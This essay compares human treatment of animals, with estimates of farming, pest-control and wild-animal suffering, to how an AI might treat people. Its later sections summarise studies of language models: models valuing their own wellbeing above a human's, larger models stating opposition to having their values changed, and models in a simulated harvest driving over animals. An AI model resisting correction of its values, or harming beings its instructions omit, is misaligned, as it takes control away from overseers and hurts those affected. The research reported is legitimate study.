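A large trade supplies the animals for Buddhist mercy releases, Tomasik's animal example of a near miss. One study estimated that nearly 700,000 animals a year pass through this trade in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. According to Scientific American, most were birds sold by a dozen families in two small markets. The SPCA, an animal charity, estimates that people in Hong Kong release 680,000 to 1,050,000 birds a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong Buddhists’ release of animals into wild needs regulating*.

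Many of the birds die soon after release. Buddhistdoor's *Rethinking Life Release* describes a Hong Kong study in which researchers fitted 12 bought birds with radio transmitters. Six died between three hours and ten days after release. With such a small sample, the true death rate could be from about 20 to 80 per cent. Applied to the SPCA's lower figure, that range would mean 140,000 to 540,000 deaths a year. Other animals die before release, from injuries in nets or from suffocation and hunger in packed crates.

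We can be more confident that suffering rose here than in any of the other cases. A wild bird that someone traps, sells and frees can at best end up as well off as it was before. The original custom, by contrast, saved animals that were about to die, and buying a fish from a restaurant tank may still help that fish. But if the restaurant replaces it, another fish dies in its place.

If a trapper offered to leave a bird alone for the same price as catching it and selling it for release, a buyer who cared only about the bird would accept. One who wanted the spiritual merit of setting a bird free would have to refuse, because there would be no bird to set free. This second buyer cares more about the act of releasing than about the animal. Some people choose fish or snails because they are cheap, so the same money frees more animals and is thought to earn more merit.

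Not everyone who buys a bird thinks this way. An expert quoted in National Geographic (2017) says that people take part in harmful releases "knowingly or not knowingly". Buyers rarely see the birds being netted or what happens to them a week after release. Telling them might stop those who care about the bird, but it would do less to persuade those who mainly want the merit. A Hong Kong conservation charity suggests they could plant trees or support a wildlife rescue centre instead.

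### Fertility control and humane traps

Some managers do accept extra cost or effort for the sake of the animals. On Assateague Island, off the American east coast, the National Park Service has controlled a herd of wild horses since the 1990s by darting mares with a contraceptive vaccine. Without a foal to carry and feed almost every year, mares stay in better condition. Those treated for at least three years lived to about 20 on average, and untreated mares to about six. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a mare that died young couldn't have had three years of treatment.

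This method reduces the herd slowly, partly because the mares live so long, and it requires horses that let people get close. In its permit, the province of Flevoland gave its reasons for rejecting the method in the Oostvaardersplassen. Deer there often run when a person is still a few hundred metres away, and the only suitable vaccine sold in the Netherlands requires two doses four to six weeks apart, then treatment at least once a year. Catching the deer would terrify and injure them. For much the same reason, a Dutch advisory council on animals recommended against moving them elsewhere, which was another alternative to shooting them.

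International standards for traps also give welfare some weight. The EU, Canada and Russia negotiated an agreement in the 1990s after the EU threatened to ban fur from countries that used leg-hold traps. A killing trap passes if at least 80 per cent of the animals in a test lose consciousness within a time limit, which is 45 seconds for stoats, two minutes for martens and five minutes for other listed species, such as beavers. Being crushed presumably hurts a beaver as much as it hurts a stoat, so the limits must partly reflect what traps could achieve.

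Like the cage-free laws, the agreement puts no limit on how many animals people may use.

### If an AI wanted to preserve people

Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around the way conservationists protect rare species. Soares and Yudkowsky reject this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of their book's online supplement, mainly because they don't expect an AI to have such a humanlike desire. They also think people would be unwise to want an AI to have it, because the human wish to preserve nature is so selective.

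People campaign to save pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out. People might also alter some of the species they choose to preserve, for example by changing screwworms so that their larvae numb the living flesh they eat. An AI might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people who have no music or never feel lonely.

Soulé's kind of conservationist wouldn't make such changes, and would leave the screwworm alone as part of a natural process. An AI with that attitude to people might be no better, because it would protect humanity's diversity and capacity to evolve but might regard a child with malaria much as Soulé's biologist regards the wounded rabbit.

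The Oostvaardersplassen is some evidence that a mixture of values can also help the weaker side. People who cared only about preserving natural processes would have left the deer to starve. The deer are better off because people also cared about hungry animals and about birds that needed the reeds. Whether an AI's other values would improve or worsen its treatment of people depends on what those values are. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that the AI would have to care specifically about people leading flourishing lives.

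Even then, its care might be uneven. About 3,200 large mammals died in a Dutch reserve where people could see them, and the protests changed government policy. Perhaps 13 million British pheasants die each season without being shot, mostly out of sight, and hardly anyone protests.

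## Whether animals suffer more from human goals or from human indifference

Most of the animals that people harm by accident die out of sight, and hardly anyone counts them. *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* (Macdonald, 2023) cites an estimate that farming kills billions of wild vertebrates a year. The estimate comes from Fischer and Lamey (2018), who calculated that growing crops in the United States alone might kill 7.3 billion animals a year, but explained why the true number is probably much lower.

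One difficulty is deciding which deaths to blame on the farmer. Tew and Macdonald (1993) put radio collars on 33 wood mice in English fields before the harvest. The combine harvester killed one of them. Predators ate another 17 soon afterwards, because the mice had lost their cover. If an owl that ate one of these mice would otherwise have eaten a vole, the harvest changed which animal died that night but didn't add a death.

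Farmers and householders also poison rodents. This is deliberate, but it is closer to indifference than to use, like killing ants in the kitchen. Macdonald estimates the number killed in Europe at 10 to 100 million a year. The usual method is poison that stops the blood from clotting, which researchers ranked among the worst for welfare when they compared six ways of controlling rats. Macdonald notes that people wouldn't tolerate such methods for most other species.

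Clearing land kills animals more slowly than a harvest does. Finn and Stephens (2017) estimate in *The invisible harm* that it kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year in the Australian states of Queensland and New South Wales. Bulldozers crush some of them. Others escape with injuries, or lose their food and shelter, and die later. AAP's *Land clearing taking a deadly toll on wildlife* gives a newer figure of 100 million, but most of these animals are reptiles, some were only displaced, and advocacy groups commissioned the work.

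Cars may kill 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year on European roads, according to *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals* (2020). Many of these animals die instantly, which is rare for animals caught at sea. Fishing boats throw back about 9 million tonnes of unwanted catch a year, roughly a tenth of their total catch, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. If these animals are the same size on average as the 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish that boats keep each year, they number 100 to 200 billion. Nets crush some, others suffocate on deck, and the drop in pressure ruptures the swim bladders of fish from deep water.

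Insects outnumber all of these put together. American farmers spray about 100 million acres with insecticide each year, which kills or harms some 3.5 quadrillion insects, according to Wild Animal Initiative's *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare* (2019). That is about 35 million per acre. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything as they die, but *Humane pesticides are massively morally urgent* describes how insecticides kill them. Some poison them over minutes or hours. Others stop them from shedding their skins, so that their own bodies crush them over several days, or damage their guts until they starve.

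### More livestock, fewer wild animals

Farming adds animals to the world, whereas human indifference mostly reduces their number. The standard figures come from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which estimated the weight of carbon in every major group of living things. Livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, about 14 times as much as all wild mammals, and poultry contain more than twice as much as wild birds. The biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by about six-sevenths since before people helped wipe out mammoths and other very large mammals. Total mammal biomass has still risen about fourfold, because the increase in people and livestock has been larger than the loss of wild mammals.

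The estimate of a fourfold rise depends on how many large animals there were before people spread, which nobody knows. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* reviews later evidence and suggests that the usual estimate of that number is too low. If so, the total has risen by less than Bar-On and colleagues thought, and wild mammals have lost even more.

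*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, avoids this problem by starting in 1850. It estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes that year, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to *Protecting Our Planet*, a news release from Weizmann USA, which supports the institute where much of the work took place.

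Weight is a poor guide to how many animals there are to suffer, though, since a grown cow weighs as much as tens of thousands of mice. Wild mammals and birds still far outnumber chickens and cattle. Vasco Grilo's *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* estimates that about 316 billion wild mammals and 50 billion wild birds are alive at any time, compared with 27 billion chickens and 1.6 billion cattle.

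The number of wild animals may have fallen much less than their total weight, because people have mainly got rid of large ones. Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, gives the example of a place with a thousand mice for every elephant. If the elephants decline by 80 per cent and the mice don't decline at all, the average species has declined by 40 per cent, but there are almost as many animals as before. There could even be more, if mice move in where larger animals used to feed. Human indifference doesn't always shrink populations, since some animals, such as rats, live well on the food people throw away.

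### Whether the missing animals would have been happy

When a farmer clears a forest, some animals die and many more never exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clearing kills 50 million animals and each spends ten hours in severe pain, for a total of 500 million hours. Suppose also that the forest, if left standing, would always have held 50 million animals, each in severe pain 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The clearing would then prevent 4.4 billion hours of severe pain a year, and within about six weeks it would have prevented as much as it caused.

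On a measure that counts only suffering, preventing a life always counts as an improvement, even if the life would have been happy. So we can't use it to judge whether clearing the forest was good for animals. The clearing may have benefited them if most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, but it was bad for them if most contain more happiness.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) tried to determine whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, using a model of evolution. In the model, animals that breed successfully feel enjoyment and those that fail suffer. Strong feelings of either kind motivate animals but use up bodily resources, and evolution makes the gap in feeling between success and failure as large as those resources allow. Since most animals fail to breed, Ng concluded that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment.

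Twenty-four years later, Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the mathematics. In Groff and Ng (2019), *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, the corrected model can go either way. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail for each one that breeds, and let *k* stand for how intense the species' feelings can be, given the resources available. With feelings that grow more slowly the more resources go into them, their example works out as:

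**enjoyment of an animal that breeds = ln[(*k* + 1)(*n* + 1) ÷ 2]**

**suffering of an animal that fails = ln[(*k* + 1)(*n* + 1) ÷ 2*n*]**

Success feels stronger than failure because it is rare, so making it intense uses few resources overall. Suppose ten animals fail for each one that breeds. If *k* is 1, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.4 and the ten failures suffer about 0.1 each, or 1.0 in total, so there is more enjoyment than suffering. If *k* is 2, the enjoyment rises to 2.8, but the failures suffer 0.5 each, or 5.0 in total, so there is more suffering.

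Nobody knows *k* for any species. Groff and Ng infer that the balance may lean further towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences, and recommend a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature than Ng's original view. The model also leaves out many experiences. For example, a sparrow that never raises a chick may still have enjoyed eating, bathing and sitting in the sun.

Other pessimists rely less on mathematics. The philosopher Oscar Horta points to hunger, disease, parasites and cold, and above all to how many young most animals have. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, but in a stable population only about two of her young will survive to replace her and her mate. If the rest can feel anything before they starve or get eaten, the typical cod's life is short and ends in suffering.

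*Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) gives the best replies to the view that wild animals' lives are mostly suffering. Most predators kill quickly, because live prey can escape. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling "dreamy" in a lion's jaws, and rats are less sensitive to pain just after meeting a cat. Even a fifteen-minute death is brief compared with a life of several years. Constant terror would also harm an animal's health, so prey probably did not evolve to live in it. Unpleasant feelings usually have pleasant counterparts too. For example, an animal that suffers from hunger also enjoys eating.

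These replies work much better for a deer than for a young cod. An animal that dies on its second day hasn't had several years of pleasure to weigh against its death. Browning and Veit deny that having many offspring must lead to much suffering, and many of the young may die before they have enough of a brain to feel anything, which would make most of these deaths neutral rather than bad.

Browning and Veit argue that intuitions can go "just as easily" in either direction until somebody measures welfare in the wild, and they don't claim to have proved that wild lives are good. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, expresses even more doubt that anyone could settle the question. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, thinks wild lives are somewhat more likely to be bad than good overall, but is very uncertain. Someone who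 is completely undecided on that question and weighs happiness and suffering equally can't say whether a change in the number of wild animals is for better or worse.

Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that thinning out a crowded population could improve welfare even if nobody knows whether the animals' lives are good, because the survivors would have more to eat, as deer do when hunting reduces their numbers. But clearing a forest doesn't have this effect for long, because it removes the food along with the animals and the survivors end up as crowded as before.

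### Tomasik's estimate for humanity as a whole

Tomasik assumes that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds and that people have reduced the number by a tenth, leaving 50 billion fewer alive at any time. Farms hold about 24 billion mammals and birds. If each of these suffers twice as much as a wild one, farming adds as much suffering as 48 billion wild animals would experience, which almost offsets the reduction in suffering from having fewer wild animals.

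Whether humans have increased or reduced animal suffering may depend on how insects are counted. Tomasik assumes that about 10^18 (a billion billion) are alive and again assumes a decline of a tenth, so there are 10^17 fewer. Suppose animals count in proportion to their neurons, and farm animals suffer five times as much as wild insects after adjusting for neurons. All the world's poultry and livestock then suffer as much as roughly 3 × 10^15 insects. The decline in insects would prevent about 30 times as much suffering as farming causes, so humanity would have greatly reduced suffering. But if animals count in proportion to their weight, the world's cattle alone are equivalent to 7 × 10^16 insects. Adding pigs, sheep and chickens could bring the total above 10^17, in which case farming would cause more suffering than the decline in insects prevents.

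The decline of a tenth is the weakest number here. Studies of falling insect numbers mostly use traps that catch flying insects, and mites and springtails in the soil may not be declining. Tomasik checked the figure against forest loss. Forest has shrunk from about 46 to 31 per cent of the world's land since before industrialisation. If it holds one and a half times as many insects per hectare as other land, this loss alone would have removed about 6 per cent of the world's insects. But people have also irrigated deserts and fertilised fields, which can feed more insects.

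Farming and indifference are also hard to separate, because much of the cleared land is pasture. Reducing Suffering's *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* says that grazing takes up 26 per cent of the world's ice-free land, and that there is a strong possibility that beef production prevents more wild suffering than it causes. A rancher uses the cattle and is indifferent to the lizards that lived on the land before. If the rancher switched to growing beans on a tenth of the land, there would be no cattle, and the rest of the land would not need to be kept clear.

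### Comparing the totals

The table below compares these harms, as far as possible, by the hours of severe pain they cause each year (disabling or worse, on Welfare Footprint's scale). It leaves out the lives that people prevent. Only the chickens' hours come from a careful study. The rest are guesses, so their ranges are wide.

The last column adjusts for differences between species using welfare ranges from Rethink Priorities. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel, compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities looked for around a hundred traits that might indicate rich or intense feelings, such as how an animal makes decisions, and lowered each estimate to account for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Its middle estimates are 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp, 0.056 for salmon and 0.002 for silkworms.

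| Animals | Number a year | Hours of severe pain each | Total, billion hours | Adjusted for species, billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 69 billion | 17–49 | 1,200–3,400 | 390–1,100 |
| Farmed fish | 86–181 billion | 0.1–100 | 9–18,000 | 0.8–1,600 |
| Laboratory mice and rats | 0.1–0.19 billion | 1–100 | 0.1–19 | 0.05–10 |
| Wild land vertebrates killed as a side effect or as pests | 1–20 billion | 0.1–100 | 0.1–2,000 | 0.03–660 |
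| Unwanted fish thrown back | 100–200 billion | 0.1–5 | 10–1,000 | 0.6–56 |
| Insects killed or harmed by insecticide | 0.1–10 quadrillion | 0.1–72 | 10,000–720 million | 20–1.4 million |

The lower figure for chickens is what would remain if every farm adopted better standards. The lower figure for farmed fish covers only a quick suffocation, and the higher one adds an assumed total of about four days of suffering while they grow. Rethink Priorities didn't rate mice or lizards, so the last column applies its pig figure (0.515) to mice and rats and its chicken figure to wild land vertebrates. The table leaves out laying hens, which would add 1,000 to 2,800 billion hours before any adjustment.

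Meat chickens suffer far more in total than laboratory mice. To match even the lowest figure for chickens, 190 million mice and rats would each have to spend more than five months in constant severe pain. The ranking would be the same if a mouse mattered ten times as much as a chicken.

Chickens also very probably suffer more in total than the land vertebrates that people kill without using. If 10 billion of these animals die each year and they matter as much as chickens, each would have to be in severe pain for two weeks to match the higher chicken total. Poison can take a week to kill a rat, but a car or a combine usually kills in seconds. The ranges in the table overlap, but even with 20 billion deaths a year, the animals would have to spend an average of about 60 hours each in severe pain to match the lowest figure for chickens.

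Farmed fish are much harder to rank. With the middle estimates, 130 billion fish would match the higher chicken total if each spent 97 hours, or about 1 per cent of a year, in severe pain. Crowded fish with parasites and torn fins could easily suffer that much. But Rethink Priorities' estimates for carp run from 0 to 0.568. The fish would need only 15 hours each to match the chickens if the highest estimate is right, but could never match them if the estimate of 0 is right.

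The estimate for insects depends almost entirely on whether they can feel. Using the silkworm figure, the 3.5 quadrillion insects on American farms would match the higher chicken total if each suffered for just ten minutes. The silkworm figure is so low mainly because silkworms may well feel nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which has a similar set of estimates, gives silkworms a middle estimate of about 0.04 if they can feel, in which case half a minute of suffering each would match the chicken total. So insecticides probably cause either no suffering or far more than every chicken farm in the world, and the average of these describes neither case well.

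Rethink Priorities calls its welfare range estimates "placeholders", and its researchers find some of them implausible, such as bees having a larger range than salmon. Weighting animals by neuron count instead makes birds and mammals matter more relative to insects, but it doesn't settle whether the chickens or the sprayed insects suffer more. A chicken has about 2,500 times as many neurons as a typical insect. By that measure, the sprayed insects would each need to suffer for about two and a half hours to match the chickens' total suffering, and some insecticides take days to kill.

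### If prevented lives count

Counting prevented lives changes the totals for indifference but not for farmed chickens or laboratory mice, which exist only because of human demand. If Tomasik's 50 billion missing mammals and birds would have spent 1 per cent of their time in severe pain, their absence prevents about 4,400 billion hours of it a year. That is more than twice the table's highest figure for wild land vertebrates, so on balance indifference would have reduced these animals' suffering.

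The same is likely true of insects. Reducing Suffering's *Humane insecticides* doesn't assume that spraying causes net harm, because spraying may prevent many insects from being born into bad lives. Less painful insecticides would still help, since they could prevent the same births with less suffering.

For birds and mammals, human goals seem to cause more suffering than human indifference, whether or not we count the lives that indifference prevents. Counting them widens the gap, because indifference then prevents more suffering than it causes. But a person who thought wild lives were mostly happy could reasonably consider clearing forests the greater wrong.

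Humanity's overall effect is much less certain. If the missing wild mammals and birds would each have spent 68 hours a year in severe pain, their absence would offset the 3,400 billion hours that meat chickens spend in such pain, and 68 hours is well within the range of reasonable guesses. Adding insects makes humanity's effect either hugely good or hugely uncertain, depending on whether insect numbers have really fallen.

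### Use and regard counted separately

Nearly all the suffering that human goals add in the table comes from use. The clearest cases of regard involve far fewer animals. British estates, for example, release up to 47 million pheasants a year. To match the meat chickens' total suffering, each pheasant would have to spend eight years in severe pain, but most live for less than a year.

But use causes more suffering than regard mostly because it involves far more animals. A flat-faced dog that struggles to breathe for an hour a day over ten years does so for about 3,650 hours, roughly 75 times as long as a meat chicken spends in severe pain, though the dog's suffering may often be milder. People eat several chickens a year and keep at most a few dogs in a lifetime. Humans have never had the means to keep 70 billion pugs, but if an agent did, and wanted them as much as people want chicken, its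 regard could easily cause more suffering than use does.

Conservation is the one form of regard that affects animals on the scale of farming. It protects about 17 per cent of the world's land, some of which people would otherwise have cleared. Suppose this land holds a sixth of the world's wild mammals and birds, and would hold a tenth fewer without protection. Conservation then keeps about 6 billion more animals alive at any time. If these animals spend 1 per cent of their time in severe pain, conservation adds about 500 billion hours of such pain a year, or roughly a sixth of the higher meat-chicken total.

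Insects would again far outweigh this. Assuming the same shares, conservation adds about 17 million billion insects. If each is in severe pain for one hour a year, and its pain is given the same weight as a silkworm's, together they suffer about 30 times as much as the world's meat chickens. An indifferent landowner would have ploughed the meadow, preventing all of this suffering and any pleasure the insects would have had.

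## Where the comparison between animals and people under AI fails

People like meat because it helped their ancestors survive, and what the animals wanted did not shape that taste. Present AI systems get their goals, if they have any, from people. Developers train a language model to predict huge amounts of human writing, then to give answers people like. Conitzer grants that this difference is a flaw in comparing AI's relation to people with people's relation to ants, since ants and humans both evolved, while AI is "of our own creation".

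An AI with this history has no reason to seek anything a human body provides, which makes a human version of the chicken farm less likely. But people wrote or rated almost everything it learned from, so its final goals are much more likely to involve people than a paperclip maximizer's are. Those goals could still give no weight to people's welfare. The danger then seems closer to what happened to pugs, which people bred for an appearance they liked at the expense of the dogs' health, than to what happened to chickens raised for meat.

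The best reply is that human writing is also full of kindness, mostly towards other humans, so an AI that learns regard for people may also learn to care about them. Researchers have started to measure what language models have learned from human writing.

### Trading lives between countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The models had to choose one. The researchers then scored each outcome so that the gap between two scores predicted how often a model chose one over the other. The largest models were surprisingly consistent, and almost never preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

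To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

**value of *N* lives = *c* × ln(*N*) + *d***

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an estimated exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life, meaning it valued the ten as much as the one. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. An AI with such preferences would have a different *w* for different people, much as people do for dogs and pigs.

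The rate of ten to one may be less sinister than it sounds, because a model could reach it through a strong preference for Japan or through a faint one combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives. If two countries have the same *c*, a gap of 2.3 between their values of *d* gives this rate when *c* is 1, but a gap of only 0.23 gives it when *c* is 0.1. A *c* that low would mean that the number of lives at stake barely affects the model's preferences. The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify that choosing one group condemns the other, so a model could interpret it as a choice between two pieces of news.

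Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a rating scale. When the scale had no midpoint, the model favoured some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. The result therefore depends on how researchers ask. Choosing the neutral option doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because a prejudiced person might also tick "no preference" whenever a form allowed it. In a separate test of five models on survey questions, even reversing the order of the answers often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

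Later work has used the same method to study other preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines how seven newer models rank animals, countries, religions and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. But as the title suggests, a model's consistent stated preferences may not influence what it does. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* compares models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which people, companies and countries they trust, care about or prefer to see gain influence, not whose lives they would save.

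### Paying to spare an animal

A ranking of lives doesn't show how much an AI would give up to save any of them. A model could rank saving Japanese people above saving Americans and still let both groups die to slightly advance another goal.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring *w* by attaching a fuel penalty to sparing animals. Nine language models each drove a pair of tractors through a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go round it, usually for 2 units of fuel. In the paper's example, a tractor starts with 208 units. No tractor ran out, and the model that killed the fewest animals was also the best harvester, so the crew gave up very little by sparing animals.

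One briefing said the crew's score depended on deliveries, teamwork and behaving as a moral agent. The other left out morality. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal, for the eight models with usable results under both briefings.

| Model | Told to act morally | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
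| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel, and the models avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks, so they were able to steer round obstacles. Without the line about morality, most of them acted as if *w* were zero. Even with that line, some drove over animals when going round would have used no extra fuel, which an agent with any positive *w* would never do.

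Some models drove over more animals when a detour used more fuel. Under the moral briefing, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of animals when the detour used 1 unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 per cent when the detour used the most fuel.

The experiment was a game, and many kind people harm characters in video games. Both briefings told the models to act as though the shift were real, but in one case DeepSeek reasoned that killing the animal was fine because "it's a game." The field also had no people in it. The experiment is mainly evidence of how a model treats beings that its instructions leave out, which is the position people would be in if an AI's goal didn't mention their welfare.

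In another test, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) had ten models book trips for users who said nothing about animals. Someone wanting a traditional spectacle in Seville, for example, could get a bullfight or a flamenco show. Picking at random would have avoided harmful trips 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19 per cent. However, the researchers had written the harmful option to match the request most closely. A human travel agent might well have booked the bullfight too, but the researchers haven't yet tested human agents.

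Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking trips and worst at sparing animals in the field. A single number for *w* may therefore be the wrong way to describe these models. The booking test requires a model to notice a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the field test shows the model both the animal and what must be given up to spare it.

### Human favourites in machine answers

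Models also seem to have learned which animals people feel sorry for. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on about a thousand remarks, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. The models classed 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist, meaning biased against animals because of their species, but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They condemned fur much more often than meat. When the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, the models refused 95 per cent of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but went along with it 59 per cent of the time for pigs, cows and chickens.

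The travel agents showed a similar pattern. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. Across the 13 destinations, models tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare.

This should mostly reassure people, because nearly everything humans write favours them. When choosing between two sinking boats, the models in Jotautaitė and colleagues' study nearly always saved one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than human adults showed. The origin of AI's goals therefore probably makes people safer from simple exploitation than farm animals are. It gives less protection against an AI that likes some human features more than others.

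### Choosing what an AI learns

People can influence an AI's goals by choosing its training data and which answers to reward, whereas hens have never influenced what farmers want. People can also test the AI before relying on it. This is probably the biggest advantage people have over animals, and it makes mass suffering less likely than the animal case suggests.

A few words can greatly change how a model treats animals. In the tractor game, adding one criterion about morality took GPT-5.6 Terra from killing every animal in its way to killing almost none. In the travel test, telling the models that they worked for a company that valued animals raised the share of harmless bookings by 17 to 77 percentage points.

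But people can also accidentally undo the safeguards they add. Brazilek and colleagues found that four bullet points about how to drive the tractor raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3 to 18 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39 per cent. The bullets didn't mention animals, and filler text of the same length had no such effect. With the bullets, Gemini reasoned more like a driver following a manual. Switching off Claude Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its kill rate from 4.5 to 94 per cent, even though the moral instruction was still there.

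Training might instil values more deeply than instructions do. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on compassionate questions and answers. Its compassion towards humans improved too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage also disappeared after the researchers trained the model on 5,000 unrelated examples, and commercial models get far more later training than that.

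The documents also presented kindness as good for efficiency and innovation. A model could learn from this to treat kindness as a useful strategy, and abandon it when it stops being useful. The hard cases for people are those in which their welfare conflicts with the AI's other goals.

Developers also have to choose the right values. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports an argument by Tse and colleagues that current alignment methods leave animals out entirely. The same kind of omission could harm people if a developer thinks only about ordinary humans and leaves out simulated ones. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data based on the broader rule that moral consideration should depend on the capacity to suffer, not on species or cognitive sophistication. Such a rule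 would protect simulated people who can suffer and stop a very clever AI from discounting people because they are less clever.

Mazeika and colleagues tried a more democratic approach, training a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations that weren't part of the training. They also found that larger models stated more opposition to having their values changed. The models didn't resist any actual change, but people may find it easier to choose an AI's values early than to correct them later.

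The best reply to this line of argument is that people who can shape an AI's values can also get them wrong. Hens had no way to make humans care about them, so they ran no risk of trying and leaving humans with values close to the ones intended but still wrong.

### Complaints and bargains

People could tell an AI which of two harms is worse, whereas researchers still have to guess whether a hen suffers more from a broken bone or from having nowhere to nest. People can also explain what they want instead, offer something in return, and report back if the new arrangement is worse. Much of the harm to pets comes from well-meaning owners who misread the animal, so speech should make that kind of harm less likely.

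Being able to complain helps much less if the listener doesn't care. A complaint can correct an agent's estimate of how much someone suffers, but if the agent gives that suffering no weight (*w* is zero), the correction changes nothing. Slaveholders went on enslaving people for centuries, even though enslaved people could describe exactly what slavery did to them. Their testimony did help persuade others who had less to lose from abolition. If a single AI held all the power, people would have nobody else to persuade, and they could bargain only if they had something the AI still needed.

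Conitzer raises a different problem, which affects even a helpful AI. In one of his stories, humans may help ants only by giving them information. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another, humans have given up asking ants what they want, and a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood physics. On the council's advice, engineers fly some ants at close to the speed of light so those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. People might likewise be unable to say what they think of an option they can't imagine.

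They could still say that something hurts, though, which would rule out many terrible options. The ants' problem is mainly that they would miss the best outcomes, whereas this comparison is about avoiding the worst ones.

A more worrying possibility is that an AI trained to please people might want their approval, and could then stop complaints by changing the people who complain. The happy office creatures in *AI 2027* can presumably speak, but they approve of everything. Speech protects people only as long as the AI treats it as information about how they feel and leaves their ability to object intact.

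### Certainty about human pain

People who eat meat often make themselves more comfortable by doubting how much animals feel. An AI could hardly doubt how much people feel, because it will have read millions of accounts of grief, toothache and childbirth. If doubt helps keep animal farming going, an AI without that doubt should be less likely to treat people in a similar way.

But doubt may be more an excuse than a cause. Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* quotes the author Meghan O'Gieblyn on how people change the test. For centuries they denied that animals were conscious because animals seemed to lack reason. Now that machines threaten to reason better than people do, people insist that feeling, which they share with animals, is what matters.

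The tractor game has a strikingly similar case. Under the moral briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig in its path was "a living creature" and went round it. Under the other briefing, at the same spot, the pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free", and Haiku drove over it. The model obviously hadn't forgotten that pigs are alive. Its reasoning brought up that fact when morality was part of the score and left it out otherwise, much as the meat-eaters in Bastian and colleagues' experiments credited a cow with less of a mind when it was going to be food. (A model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does, so the resemblance could be superficial.)

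An AI might also accept that people suffer but think that the suffering of less intelligent beings matters less. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a life-saving medicine. When both had the same mental abilities, the models had no preference. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee, whereas people favoured the human regardless. The models' choices seemed to depend more on ability than on species. That standard is fairer to chimpanzees, but an AI that applied it to itself would have a reason to put its own interests, or those of other AIs, above people's.

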